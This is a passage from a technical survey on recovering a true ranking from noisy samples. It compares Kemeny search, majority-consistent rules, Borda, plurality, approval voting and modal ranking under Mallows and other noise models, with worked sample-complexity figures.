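steps. The programme divides the positions into halves, quarters and so on, down to pairs of positions. For the block of positions from i to j, it asks which alternatives could end up there. Those that start between i + R and j − R must, and those that start outside i − R to j + R can't. Only about 4R alternatives near the two ends are in doubt, so there are at most 2^(4R) possible sets for each block.

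For each set, the programme finds and stores the best order by trying every way to divide the set between the two halves of the block. Only alternatives near the middle could go in either half, so there are at most 2^(2R) ways. The best order of each half is already in the table, and only pairs near the boundary need a new comparison, which takes order R² steps. Multiplying these numbers and adding over all blocks gives the bound.

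With 1,000 alternatives and R = 5, the formula gives 1,000 × 25 × 2^30, or about 2.7 × 10^13 steps, which takes seven and a half hours at a billion steps per second. At R = 6 it takes about a month, and at R = 10 more than three million years. Running time grows in proportion to the number of alternatives, but each extra place of displacement multiplies it by more than 64, so a good starting order is essential.

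For complete rankings, Braverman and Mossel start from the average positions, which are within order (ln m)/(βn) of the true positions. When R is of that order, 2^(6R) is a power of m whose exponent shrinks with more samples, so the running time is polynomial and approaches linear in m. For partial rankings, Fotakis and colleagues start from the positional estimator instead, because average positions can be misleading.

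The starting order is close to the true ranking, but the programme needs it to be close to the Kemeny ranking. Braverman and Mossel show that the Kemeny ranking is also close to the true one. Suppose that it put the k-th best alternative far too low. Moving that alternative back up can't lower the cost, so many better alternatives must also be in place k or lower. The same number of alternatives whose true rank is k or worse must then stand above place k. Moving the k − 1 truly best alternatives to the front, without changing the order among them or among the rest, gives a new ranking. Nearly all the pairs that this corrects are far apart in the true ranking, so more than two-thirds of the samples support the correction. The new ranking therefore costs less, which is impossible because the Kemeny ranking has the lowest cost.

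With partial rankings this argument costs further factors of 1/f. Fotakis and colleagues find a Kemeny ranking, with probability at least 1 − m^(−α), in about

m^(1 + O((2 + α)/(βf⁴n))) · 2^(O(1/(βf³)))

steps. They also have a cheaper target, a ranking at least as probable as the truth given the samples. The search then only has to reach as far as the true ranking, and f⁴ and f³ become f² and f. If every pair appears only once or so, the exponent for the Kemeny ranking is of order 1/(βf³), compared with 1/β⁴ for Braverman and Mossel's method on single comparisons with small β. Constants aside, longer samples therefore make the problem easier when f is greater than β.

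These guarantees are asymptotic, and the constants in the proofs are far too large to be practical. For β = 2 and a failure probability of order 1/m, Braverman and Mossel's proof requires a search radius R of at least 346 places, even with complete rankings. With 20 alternatives, a radius that large doesn't rule out any ranking. A user would have to choose R based on the time available. The programme would then return the best ranking within R places of the starting order, but a better one might lie further away.

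### Experiments with twenty alternatives

Fotakis and colleagues tested the positional estimator on synthetic data with m = 20. In one experiment, with β = 2, they searched for the number of samples at which the estimator returns the true ranking 95% of the time. They used binary search, estimating the success rate for each candidate number from 100 profiles, and averaged 100 searches for each value of f. The number of samples grew in proportion to 1/f, as the theory predicts, and did so again when they drew the sets of alternatives at random.

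Another experiment, with β = 0.3, measured the average Kendall tau distance between the estimate and the true ranking over 100 profiles for each sample size. The distance fell smoothly as the sample size grew, for each value of f.

The recovery experiment uses very little noise. At β = 2, a sampled ranking puts two neighbouring items in the right order 88% of the time, and by an exact binomial calculation, nine complete rankings are enough to recover all 20 positions with probability 95%. An estimate from 100 profiles has a standard error of about two percentage points near 95%, so a single search can easily stop at the wrong number of samples, and averaging removes only part of that error.

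Neither experiment varies m, so neither tests the logarithm in the bounds. The distance experiment reports an average over pairs, while the theorem limits the largest displacement of any alternative. Fotakis and colleagues did not run the top-k procedure or the Kemeny ranking search, compare the positional estimator with any other rule, or use real rankings.

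## How do majority rules compare with Borda, plurality and other scoring rules?

On Mallows samples with φ = 1/2, Borda's rule needs about one and a half times as many samples as a majority rule to recover the whole true ranking. With 30 alternatives, plurality needs more than a hundred million times as many as a majority rule. Borda can do better than majority rules under other kinds of noise.

Borda and plurality are positional scoring rules, which give points for each position in each sample and sort the alternatives by total points. The best-known ones differ only in their points:

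| Rule | Points for positions 1 to m |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, …, 0 |
| Veto | 1, 1, …, 1, 0 |
| k-approval | 1 for each of the first k positions, then 0 |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/m |
| Borda | m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0 |

### Plurality and the bottom of the ranking

Plurality uses only the first place in each sample. Let aᵢ be the i-th best alternative. Take any ranking with aᵢ first, and swap aᵢ with aᵢ₊₁. The two are neighbours in the true ranking, so the swap adds exactly 1 to the distance and multiplies the probability by φ. It also matches each ranking that has aᵢ first with exactly one that has aᵢ₊₁ first. Each alternative therefore comes first φ times as often as the one just above it, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

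Pr[aᵢ comes first] = φ^(i−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

With φ = 1/2 and 30 alternatives, the i-th best alternative comes first with probability almost exactly 1/2^i. The best alternative comes first in about half of the samples, and the worst in about one in a billion.

Plurality can't tell the last two alternatives apart until one of them has come first in some sample. Caragiannis and colleagues derive a lower bound from this. Compare two possible true rankings that differ only in the order of the last two alternatives. While neither has come first, every list of first places is equally likely under both truths, so the rule's chances of being right under the two truths add up to at most 1. In n samples, the chance that either alternative comes first is at most n times the sum of their first-place probabilities. For ε up to 1/4, it follows that plurality needs

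n ≥ 1/(8φ^(m−2))

samples, however it breaks ties. With m = 30 and φ = 1/2, that is 2^28/8, or about 34 million. Chernoff's bound gives 155 samples as enough for any PM-c rule at ε = 0.05.

The actual gap between plurality and the PM-c rules is larger. Among samples that rank aᵢ or aᵢ₊₁ first, aᵢ is first with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is also the probability that any sample ranks aᵢ above aᵢ₊₁. Plurality therefore orders two neighbours by a majority vote among only the samples that rank one of them first. With 30 alternatives, about three samples in a billion rank either of the last two first. By direct calculation, plurality needs about nine billion samples to reach 95% accuracy, while every PM-c rule needs at most 73.

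The exponential growth depends on φ being fixed. In the normalised Mallows model, where φ approaches 1 as m grows, the chance that one of the last two alternatives comes first falls only in proportion to 1/m. Plurality's disadvantage therefore grows in proportion to m, although the constant factor can be large.

### Finding only the winner

Plurality does much better when the goal is only to find the best alternative. At φ = 1/2, plurality needs about 32 samples to have a 95% chance of ranking the best alternative first, and the positional estimator needs about 25. Neither number grows noticeably with m, because the main rival is always the second-best alternative, which comes first half as often. Caragiannis and colleagues contrast their lower bound with work by Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg, who found plurality not far from optimal in a setting with one correct alternative.

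*Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang, 2020) measures how often plurality picks the same winner as other rules, using 1,000 Mallows profiles with seven candidates for each setting. At φ = 0.7, the plurality winner was also the Copeland winner in 91% of profiles with 100 voters and in all profiles with 500. At φ = 0.9 with 500 voters, the two agreed in 73% of profiles, and using ballots that ranked the top two candidates raised this to 84%. These figures measure agreement with Copeland's method on complete rankings, and that method may itself pick the wrong winner at φ = 0.9.

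### Veto and the middle of the ranking

The veto rule counts only last places, so it is the reverse of plurality. By symmetry, the worst alternative comes last most often, and each other alternative comes last φ times as often as the one just below it in the true ranking. Veto orders the worst two alternatives after a handful of samples, but it needs about nine billion to order the best two of 30.

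Adding the two scores together helps to rank alternatives near the top and bottom, but those in the middle remain hard to separate. With 30 alternatives and φ = 1/2, the 15th-best comes first about once in 33,000 samples and last about once in 66,000. For the 16th-best, these frequencies are reversed. Samples that separate the two are therefore rare, and the combined rule needs about 390,000 samples for 95% accuracy.

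### Approving several alternatives

In k-approval, each voter names a set of k favourites without ranking them. A vote helps to order two alternatives only if exactly one of them is in the set. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) proves that under the Mallows model, the number of votes needed to recover the true ranking grows exponentially with the number of alternatives m, for every k.

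Changing k only changes which pairs are hard to order. A sample rarely moves an alternative far from its true position, so approvals mostly help to order alternatives near position k. If k is in the top half, the last two alternatives are at least about m/2 places away from it, and if k is in the bottom half, the top two are. An argument like the one for plurality then gives a lower bound of order φ^(−m/2) on the number of samples. In the example with 30 alternatives, the best choice is k = 15. The last alternative gets into the top half once in 33,000 samples and the one above it twice as often, so 15-approval also needs about 390,000 samples.

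Caragiannis and Micha also prove that asking each voter to approve a random number of alternatives makes the sample complexity polynomial in m. If each voter's number is drawn uniformly from 1 to m − 1, a voter who ranks an alternative in position j approves it with probability (m − j)/(m − 1), which is its Borda score divided by m − 1. Counting approvals is therefore a noisy version of Borda's rule.

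The chance that the random cutoff falls between two neighbours is of order 1/m, so for fixed φ this method needs order m ln(m/ε) samples, or about 800 samples in the example. A researcher could collect 800 sets of approvals instead of 73 complete rankings if approving is much less work than ranking 30 alternatives.

### How many samples Borda needs

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that gives fewer points to each lower position needs at most order (β*)² · m² · ln(m/ε) samples, where β* is the largest drop in points between neighbouring positions divided by the smallest. Borda's drops are all equal, so β* = 1 and the bound is of order m² ln(m/ε). For the harmonic rule, the largest drop is 1 − 1/2 and the smallest is 1/(m − 1) − 1/m, so β* = m(m − 1)/2 and the bound is of order m⁶ ln(m/ε). The theorem doesn't cover plurality, veto and k-approval, because they give some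 neighbouring positions the same points.

For fixed φ, the factor of m² in Borda's bound is unnecessary. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the scores and so allows for every sample putting two neighbours m − 1 places apart, although such swings are extremely rare. Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024), in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*, prove that a sample puts an alternative in a given position t places from its true one with probability at most φ^t. Braverman and Mossel rely on the same kind of geometric tail. Sima and colleagues use it to prove that Borda recovers the true ranking from order ln(m/ε) samples for any fixed φ, the same order as a majority rule.

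Their proof gives a logarithmic bound with a very large constant. For 30 alternatives, φ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about ten million samples, compared with about 184,000 for the polynomial bound of Caragiannis and colleagues. The logarithmic bound is smaller only above roughly 200 alternatives. The printed constant is also slightly too small for the last step of the proof at φ = 1/2, but raising it by about 6% fixes the step without changing the bound's order of growth.

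Under the Mallows model, if a is immediately above b in the true ranking, swapping them in any sample multiplies its probability by φ or 1/φ, wherever they stand. A sample therefore has them in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), whether it puts them one place apart or twenty. Borda still weights each sample's vote on the pair by the number of places between them, while the positional estimator gives each sample one vote.

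These weights don't grow with m. If a is in position i of the true ranking, its average lead over b per sample, in places, is

q(i) + q(m − i) − 1,

where q(d) is the chance that a sample correctly orders two alternatives d places apart. The lead is at most 1. It also equals (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) times the average distance between a and b, so this distance is at most (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), or three places at φ = 1/2, however long the ranking. Because of the geometric tails, the variance has a limit that doesn't depend on m either. A version of Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the size of rare large values, then gives order ln(m/ε) again.

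The uneven weights still waste information. At φ = 1/2, a weighted vote of n samples is about as reliable as an equally weighted vote of 2n/3, so Borda needs about 1.5 times as many samples as a majority rule. With more noise it needs at most about twice as many, because the fraction of samples effectively lost at the ends of a long ranking approaches one half as φ approaches 1.

The table gives the numbers for 30 alternatives, φ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05. The figures for the scoring rules are close approximations, calculated by adding up the errors for neighbouring pairs.

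| Rule | Samples for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any rule at all | at least 63 |
| Positional estimator, Copeland, Kemeny and every other PM-c rule | at most 73 |
| Borda | about 110 |
| Approval with a random number of approvals | about 800 |
| 15-approval | about 390,000 |
| Plurality plus veto | about 390,000 |
| Plurality or veto alone | about 9 billion |

The harmonic rule probably needs far fewer samples than its m⁶ bound. A single first place can give an alternative from the bottom of the ranking as many points as hundreds of small improvements, but the probability of such a jump falls exponentially with its length, while the points gained grow only polynomially.

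### Rules that follow positions

Caragiannis and colleagues define a positional counterpart to PM-c rules. For each alternative a and each j from 1 to m − 1, let s_j(a) be the number of samples that rank a in the first j places. Alternative a position-dominates b if s_j(a) > s_j(b) for every j. This relation can't form a cycle, but it can leave pairs undecided. A rule is position-dominance consistent (PD-c) if, whenever the relation decides every pair, the rule returns the resulting ranking.

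Every positional scoring rule is PD-c. Up to a constant, an alternative's total score is the sum over j of s_j(a) times the drop in points after position j. If a position-dominates b, every term is at least as large for a and at least one is larger, so a scores higher. The Bucklin rule, which ranks alternatives by the smallest j at which a majority of samples place them among the first j positions, is also PD-c.

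A profile of 11 samples shows that no rule can be both PM-c and PD-c:

| Number of samples | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a b c |
| 2 | b a c |
| 3 | b c a |
| 2 | c a b |

In pairwise majorities, a beats b by 6 to 5, a beats c by 6 to 5, and b beats c by 9 to 2. Every PM-c rule must return a b c. By position, the counts are:

| Alternative | First place | First two places |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 8 |
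| b | 5 | 9 |
| c | 2 | 5 |

In this profile, b position-dominates a, and a position-dominates c, so every PD-c rule must return b a c. No scoring rule can rank alternative a first.

The two families disagree because the three samples b c a put b two places above a, while all six samples that favour a put it just one place above b. Borda counts each of those three samples twice as heavily as each of the six, which is enough to overturn the majority. If the data came from a Mallows model, this extra weight would be a mistake. In that model, a b c and b a c differ only in the order of a and b, so the only relevant evidence is how many samples put each one ahead. That evidence only weakly favours a b c, which is 1/φ times as probable as b a c, or twice as probable at φ = 1/2.

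All PM-c and PD-c rules are accurate in the limit under the Mallows model. A better alternative is always more likely than a worse one to be among the first j places, so with enough samples the position counts put the alternatives in the true order, as the pairwise majorities do. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that the rule that returns the most frequent ranking is also accurate in the limit, so this property guarantees little about accuracy with fewer samples. With 30 alternatives and φ = 1/2, the true ranking appears only about once in 310 million samples.

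### Why Borda does better on Plackett–Luce data

In the Plackett–Luce model, where a better alternative has a larger weight, the distance between two alternatives in a sampled ranking contains information about which is better.

Suppose a Plackett–Luce model has many alternatives with almost equal weights, and the weight of a is e^θ times the weight of b for a small θ. In a direct comparison, a leads b by an average of θ/2 votes per sample, with a standard deviation of 1. Under Borda, a leads by an average of mθ/4 points per sample, with a standard deviation of about m/√6. Dividing each lead by its standard deviation gives 0.50θ for the pairwise majority and 0.61θ for Borda. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so a majority rule needs about 1.5 times as many samples as Borda. For Mallows data at φ = 1/2, Borda needs more samples than a majority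 rule. The maximum likelihood estimate for the Plackett–Luce model has a ratio of 0.71θ, so it needs half as many samples as a majority rule.

Borda can gain accuracy from comparisons with third alternatives. If a usually beats c and b usually loses to c, then a probably has a larger weight than b, even in samples that don't compare a and b directly. A majority rule ignores this evidence when it orders a and b. In a Mallows model, however, these comparisons only add noise to the ordering of two neighbours, because the model treats both neighbours the same way relative to every other alternative.

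### What simulations found

This explanation fits the simulations by Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues. On Plackett–Luce data, a fitted model of pairwise comparisons that gives each alternative a weight did slightly better than the other methods. On Mallows data, that model became visibly worse, and Copeland's method did far better than all the others, including Borda. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues suggest that because the Mallows model depends only on the order of alternatives, it suits methods that reduce each pair to a winner.

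In experiments on Mallows data, a version of the Slater rule was significantly better than a version of the Kemeny rule. This is consistent with the Kemeny rule's optimality, which applies to complete rankings. When each ranking reveals only the comparison between two fixed positions, some pairs appear much more often than others, and the Kemeny rule gives them more weight for that reason alone.

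On data from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten types of sushi, all the methods performed about equally well. Each method's target was its own ranking from the complete data, so the test measures how much a method's ranking changes when it uses one comparison per person, not which method is closest to the truth.

Sima and colleagues tested Borda against a rule based on Lehmer codes. The Lehmer code of a sampled ranking lists the alternatives in a fixed order and records, for each one, how many earlier alternatives on the list the sample ranks below it. The rule takes the most common value of each entry across the samples and converts the result back into a ranking. In simulations with φ up to 0.6 and 100 repetitions per setting, the two rules were almost equally accurate when the fixed order was the true ranking. Otherwise Borda was significantly better. A user who doesn't know the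 true ranking can't choose the fixed order to match it, so Borda is safer.

### Choosing a rule from the data

The choice between these rules depends on a noise model that users rarely know. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose using the data to choose a rule. Their method randomly splits the voters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and chooses the rule whose two outputs are closest on average. They also prove that if every candidate rule is PM-c, the combined procedure is PM-c too.

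One study compared rules on simulated profiles in which 100 voters each rank 10 of 100 items, and each item appears in 10 rankings. The comparison included Borda, plurality, veto and a scoring rule with points tuned to the data, but not Copeland's method. On Mallows data, the Kemeny rule was both the most consistent between groups and the closest to the true ranking. On Plackett–Luce data, the maximum likelihood estimate for that model came first on both measures. The agreement between the two measures matters because only consistency can be observed in real data, and a consistent rule can still be far from the true ranking.

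Berker and colleagues then applied the method to reviews of proposals for observing time on the Atacama Large Millimeter Array, a radio telescope. In one round, 1,635 reviewers each ranked 10 proposals, and each proposal had 10 reviewers. Borda, the tuned scoring rule and the Plackett–Luce estimate were about equally consistent, and the Kemeny rule was notably less consistent. Trimmed Borda, which drops each proposal's best and worst position, was less consistent than ordinary Borda. Rules that use more of each ranking were generally more consistent. For example, plurality plus veto was more consistent than plurality or veto alone.

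Sparse data may be part of the explanation. The 1,635 reviewers made 73,575 pairwise comparisons, but there are about 1.3 million pairs of proposals, so at least 94% of the pairs were never compared. Methods that give each proposal a score can rank two proposals without a direct comparison. The Kemeny rule has to infer their order from chains of comparisons, most of which rest on a single reviewer's opinion.

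The positional estimator would probably behave much like Borda when two proposals rarely share more than one reviewer, because a pairwise majority is then just that reviewer's opinion. The number of rivals a proposal beats is almost the same as its Borda score, which is the number of times a reviewer ranked another proposal below it. Majority rules differ much from Borda only when the same pairs appear together repeatedly.

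## Do the guarantees survive noise that the Mallows model does not describe?

PM-c rules recover the true ranking from enough independent samples if, for every pair of alternatives, a sample is more likely to put the pair in its true order than in the reverse order. All the pairwise majorities are then correct. If the reverse order is more likely for even one pair, the majority graph does not converge to the true ranking, and some PM-c rules fail however much data there is.

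If another kind of noise gives the true order of every pair an average lead of at least δ per sample, the earlier bound on the number of samples also holds, with δ in place of (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

### Noise that falls with distance

Caragiannis and colleagues look for weaker assumptions that still guarantee correct majorities. For any distance d between rankings, a noise model is d-monotone if rankings closer to the truth are always more probable and rankings at equal distances are equally probable. The Mallows model is monotone in the Kendall tau distance, but so are models in which the probability falls linearly with distance, or barely changes up to distance 5 and then drops sharply.

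A distance d is *majority-concentric* if, for every true ranking, every k and every pair of alternatives, at least half of the rankings within distance k of the true ranking order that pair correctly. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that all PM-c rules are accurate in the limit for every d-monotone noise model exactly when d is majority-concentric.

One direction of the proof pairs up rankings. Suppose a is above b in the true ranking. List the rankings that put a above b from nearest to furthest from the truth, and do the same for those that put b above a. If d is majority-concentric, the i-th ranking on the first list is never further from the truth than the i-th on the second. Otherwise, the rankings within some distance of the truth would include more with b above a than with a above b. Closer rankings are more probable, so the i-th ranking on the first list is at least as probable as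 its partner. The first list starts with the true ranking, which is strictly more probable than any other. Summing over both lists shows that a sample puts a above b with probability greater than 1/2.

For the other direction, suppose b beats a in the election for some k. A noise model can spread nearly all its probability almost evenly over the rankings within distance k, with slightly more for the closer ones, and leave a tiny amount for the rest. Then b ranks above a in most samples, so the majority graph doesn't reduce to the true ranking.

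This can happen even with three alternatives. Let two different rankings be at distance 1 if swapping the first-placed alternative with another turns one into the other, and at distance 2 otherwise. If the truth is a b c, the rankings within distance 1 are a b c, b a c and c b a. A monotone noise model could give them probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%. With enough votes, b then beats a with about 64% of the votes, and both beat c with about 68%, so every PM-c rule returns b a c, although a b c is the most common ranking.

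The corresponding result for PD-c rules, the family that includes Borda and plurality, uses positions. A distance d is *position-concentric* if, whenever a is above b in the truth, the following holds for every j below m: at least as many rankings within distance k have a in the first j places as have b there, for every k, with strictly more for some k. All PD-c rules are accurate in the limit for every d-monotone noise model exactly when d is position-concentric. The strict inequality has to be part of the definition because the true ranking, which always separates a and b in a pairwise comparison, may have both or neither in the first j places.

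### Which distances qualify

Caragiannis and colleagues show that three common distances, Kendall tau, footrule and maximum displacement, satisfy both conditions. The footrule distance adds up how many places each alternative has moved, and the maximum displacement distance is the largest of these moves.

Swapping two correctly ordered alternatives in a sample always increases the Kendall tau distance from the truth, but it can leave the footrule distance and the maximum displacement unchanged. If the truth is a b c, swapping b and c in the sample b c a gives c b a, and both samples have a footrule distance of 4 and a maximum displacement of 2. The matching argument only requires that such a swap never reduce either distance. It never does, because giving the higher of the two places to the alternative that belongs higher minimises both the sum of their displacements and the larger of the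 two.

The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps, not necessarily of neighbours, that turns one ranking into another. The Hamming distance is the number of places in which two rankings differ. Caragiannis and colleagues exclude both from their general results because plurality fails under them. With truth a b c, their distances are:

| Sample | Cayley distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
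| a b c | 0 | 0 |
| a c b, b a c, c b a | 1 | 2 |
| b c a, c a b | 2 | 3 |

Alternatives b and c each come first in one ranking from the middle row and one from the last row. Any noise model that is monotone in either distance therefore makes them equally likely to come first, and plurality orders them at random no matter how many rankings it receives. These distances ignore how far an alternative has moved, so a third-placed alternative is as likely to reach the top as a second-placed one. Plurality can still identify the best alternative, which comes first more often than any other.

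The failure of plurality does not extend to majority rules. In the table, a sample puts b above c more often than c above b, because the true ranking is more probable than any ranking in the middle row and the other rankings leave c no larger advantage. The same holds with more alternatives. For m ≥ 3 and two alternatives t places apart, count the rankings within Cayley distance k that order them correctly and subtract those that don't. The difference is the coefficient of x^(m−k−1) in

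x(x + 1)⋯(x + m − 3) · (x + 2t − 2),

and no coefficient of this product is negative. The Cayley distance is therefore majority-concentric, and a similar count shows that the Hamming distance is too. Every PM-c rule, including the positional estimator, is accurate in the limit under both kinds of noise.

### The rule that returns the most frequent ranking

The true ranking has distance 0 from itself, so under any d-monotone noise it is more probable than every other ranking. A rule that returns the most frequent ranking in the profile is therefore accurate in the limit for every distance. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove in *Modal Ranking* that, within a very large family of rules, this is essentially the only one with that property.

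The family consists of PM-c rules, PD-c rules and most generalised scoring rules. A generalised scoring rule converts each vote into a list of numbers, adds up the lists, and chooses its output based only on the order of the totals. Borda, Kemeny, Copeland, ranked pairs and almost every other common rule can be written this way. The theorem also requires that a rule has "no holes": if it returns σ on almost all profiles close to a given one, it must return σ on that profile too. All the common rules that Caragiannis and colleagues check meet this requirement with random tie-breaking.

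The proof takes any profile with a single most frequent ranking σ and constructs a distance for which the profile's frequencies form a monotone noise model whose true ranking is σ. A rule that is accurate for every distance must return σ on large samples from this model. Those samples have nearly the same frequencies as the original profile, so by the no-holes condition the rule must also return σ on the original profile.

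Every PM-c rule fails in a separate example. Suppose the truth is b a c and samples are b a c with probability 4/9, a b c with probability 3/9 and a c b with probability 2/9. Alternative a beats b by 5/9 to 4/9, a always beats c, and b beats c by 7/9 to 2/9, so every PM-c rule returns a b c. The distance that makes this noise monotone is artificial, since it was designed to fit these probabilities and doesn't treat all true rankings alike. However, the earlier example with exchanges of the first place shows that majorities can also fail when the distance treats all true rankings alike.

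Modal ranking gets this robustness by ignoring nearly all the information in the data. A vote one swap away from the true ranking does not count toward it. With ten alternatives, there are 3.6 million rankings, and in most profiles of ordinary size each appears at most once. Even under a Mallows model with φ = 1/2, the true ranking makes up only 0.34% of samples, and each of the nine rankings one swap away makes up half as much. Modal ranking needs roughly 10,000 samples to pick the true ranking with 95% probability, while 55 are enough for any PM-c rule. It can also lower an alternative's position after a voter moves that alternative up, because the change may split the votes for the leading ranking.

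### Stochastic transitivity

A distance-based model assigns a probability to every ranking, but it is often easier to make assumptions only about the pairwise probabilities. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a sample ranks a above b.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if p(a, b) ≥ 1/2 and p(b, c) ≥ 1/2, then p(a, c) ≥ 1/2. The strict version replaces each ≥ with >. If no pair is exactly tied, either version means that the majorities of an infinitely large profile contain no cycle.

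*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires an order of the alternatives in which a higher alternative does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent, so if a is above b, then p(a, c) ≥ p(b, c) for every c. This rules out an alternative that narrowly beats its nearest rival but does much worse than that rival against everyone else. Papers use SST for both the strict and the strong condition, so the abbreviation is easy to misread.

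The difference between the weak and strong conditions determines whether Borda and majority rules agree. Suppose samples have these probabilities:

| Sample | Probability |
|---|---|
| a b c | 51% |
| b c a | 48% |
| c b a | 1% |

In this example, 51% of voters rank a above b, 51% rank a above c, and 99% rank b above c. The strict weak condition holds, and the majority ranking is a b c. Per 100 voters, the Borda scores are 102 for a, 148 for b and 50 for c, so Borda returns b a c. The strong condition fails because b does far better than a against c.

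With this noise, PM-c rules converge on the order in which a majority prefers each alternative to the next, while Borda converges on the order of average performance against the field. The most frequent ranking is a b c, so if the noise were monotone in any distance, the true ranking would have to be a b c. A PM-c rule needs about 6,800 samples to return that ranking with 95% probability, because a leads b by only two votes in a hundred.

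Anna Korba, Stephan Clémençon and Eric Sibony proved in 2017, without assuming a parametric model, that the Kemeny rule has the same target as the pairwise majorities under weak stochastic transitivity. As *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) recounts, the rankings with the smallest expected Kendall tau distance to a random sample are then exactly those that agree with every untied pairwise majority. Under the strict version of this condition, the only such ranking is the Copeland ranking.

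Korba and colleagues also bound the error for a finite number of samples. Their low-noise condition requires every p(a, b) to differ from 1/2 by at least some h. *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (2018) reports that the sample's majorities are then very probably free of cycles too, and that the expected extra distance of the sample's Kemeny ranking from a random vote falls exponentially with the number of samples. *A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking* (2020) applies the same condition to predicting a person's ranking from their characteristics, where transitivity must hold separately for each set of characteristics.

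### Counting wins without a model

When the data consist of single comparisons, a simple method that doesn't use majorities is to count how many comparisons each alternative wins. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse this method without assuming any form of transitivity. They call it the Copeland method, but in the terms used here it is a version of Borda, because it counts individual comparisons and not majorities.

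They define the score of an alternative as its chance of beating an opponent chosen at random, and the goal is to recover the order of the scores. Each pair gets n chances to be compared, and each chance produces a comparison with probability f. Let Δ be the difference between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th highest scores. If

Δ ≥ 8 · √(ln m / (mfn)),

counting wins finds the correct top k with an error probability of at most 1/m^14. If the 8 becomes 1/7, every method fails with probability at least 1/7 on some problem with that gap, provided that m is at least 7 and the data aren't extremely sparse. The lower bound holds even if the data come from a Bradley–Terry model, which is the Plackett–Luce model for single comparisons. The same condition on every neighbouring gap gives the whole ranking.

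Shah and Wainwright need no assumptions because they define the true ranking as the order of the scores. In the example with 51%, 48% and 1%, the scores put b first, so counting wins is correct by definition and every PM-c rule is wrong. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the scores agree with the underlying order, so counting wins does not conflict with PM-c rules.

"Optimal" refers to the worst case for a given gap in scores, and majorities can do much better on other problems. If the better alternative wins every comparison with the same probability 1/2 + γ, neighbours in the ranking differ only in their comparisons with each other, so their scores differ by 2γ/m. Shah and Wainwright's bound for the whole ranking is then of order m³ ln m/γ² comparisons, while majorities need order m² ln m/γ². If the comparisons instead follow a Bradley–Terry model with nearly equal weights, counting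 wins needs about m times fewer comparisons than majorities, because every comparison with a third alternative is informative. These factors of m apply to independent comparisons. With complete rankings, Borda's advantage is only the earlier factor of about 1.5, because the comparisons within a ranking are closely related.

Rajkumar and Agarwal, in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), instead use the ranking with the fewest expected pairwise disagreements as the target. They show that Rank Centrality and a least-squares method reach it when the data follow a Bradley–Terry model. A version of Borda's count reaches it under a broader low-noise condition, in which the likelier winner of each pair also has the better average record. So does the maximum likelihood estimate for the Bradley–Terry model, even if that model is wrong.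 The 51% example violates this condition, since a beats b but has the worse average record. Rajkumar and Agarwal also propose a method based on support vector machines that works under a still more general condition.

Parametric assumptions may also save less data than expected. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies algorithms that choose which pairs to compare next. If no comparison has a nearly certain outcome, assuming a Bradley–Terry or similar model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor. In the paper's simulations, algorithms that rely on such a model were quite sensitive to violations of it.

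### Which rules are optimal for some noise

A rule can also be defended as the maximum likelihood estimator for some kind of noise, even if not for Mallows noise. Conitzer and Sandholm ask which common rules have this property when votes are independent and identically distributed. Without independence every rule has it, because one can choose a noise model that gives probability 0 to every profile on which the rule would be wrong.

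Their test combines two sets of votes. If σ is the most likely truth given each set separately, it is also the most likely truth given both together, because the likelihoods multiply. A rule that returns σ on each set but something else on their union can't be a maximum likelihood estimator.

| Rule | Maximum likelihood for a ranking | Maximum likelihood for a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules such as Borda, plurality and veto | yes | yes |
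| Single transferable vote | yes | no |
| Copeland, ranked pairs, maximin, Bucklin | no | no |

Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, and maximin ranks alternatives by their worst pairwise result.

The positional estimator also fails the test. Take the samples a b c d, b c d a and d a b c. As shown earlier, the estimator returns a b c d, b a c d, a b d c or b a d c, each with probability 1/4, so these four would have to be equally likely truths. On the single sample a b c d it returns only that ranking. Two copies of the three-sample profile plus the single sample should therefore make a b c d the unique most likely truth. But d still beats a there by 4 to 3, and none of the other majorities changes, so the estimator again chooses among all four rankings at random.

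This result says little about how well the rules cope with unfamiliar noise. For scoring rules, Conitzer and Sandholm use noise that gives a vote the probability proportional to

m^(s₁) · (m − 1)^(s₂) ⋯ 1^(s_m),

where sᵢ is the number of points that the vote gives to the i-th best alternative. With three alternatives and Borda points, the truth a b c has probability 37.5%, and samples order a and b correctly 62.5% of the time, b and c 71% of the time, and a and c 81% of the time. In general, swapping two correctly ordered alternatives never makes a vote more probable under this noise, and it makes some votes less probable. All PM-c rules are therefore accurate in the limit even under the noise for which Borda, or any other scoring rule, is the best guess.

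### Voters who talk to each other

Independence between votes is often the least realistic assumption. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) replaces it with a model in which voters form their opinions by talking to each other. Each alternative has a true quality, and each conversation between two connected voters produces a noisy estimate of every quality, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true value. Each voter averages the estimates from all their conversations, possibly with unequal weights, and submits the resulting ranking. Two voters who talk to each other share an estimate, so their votes are correlated. The voting rule receives only the rankings, with no information about the network.

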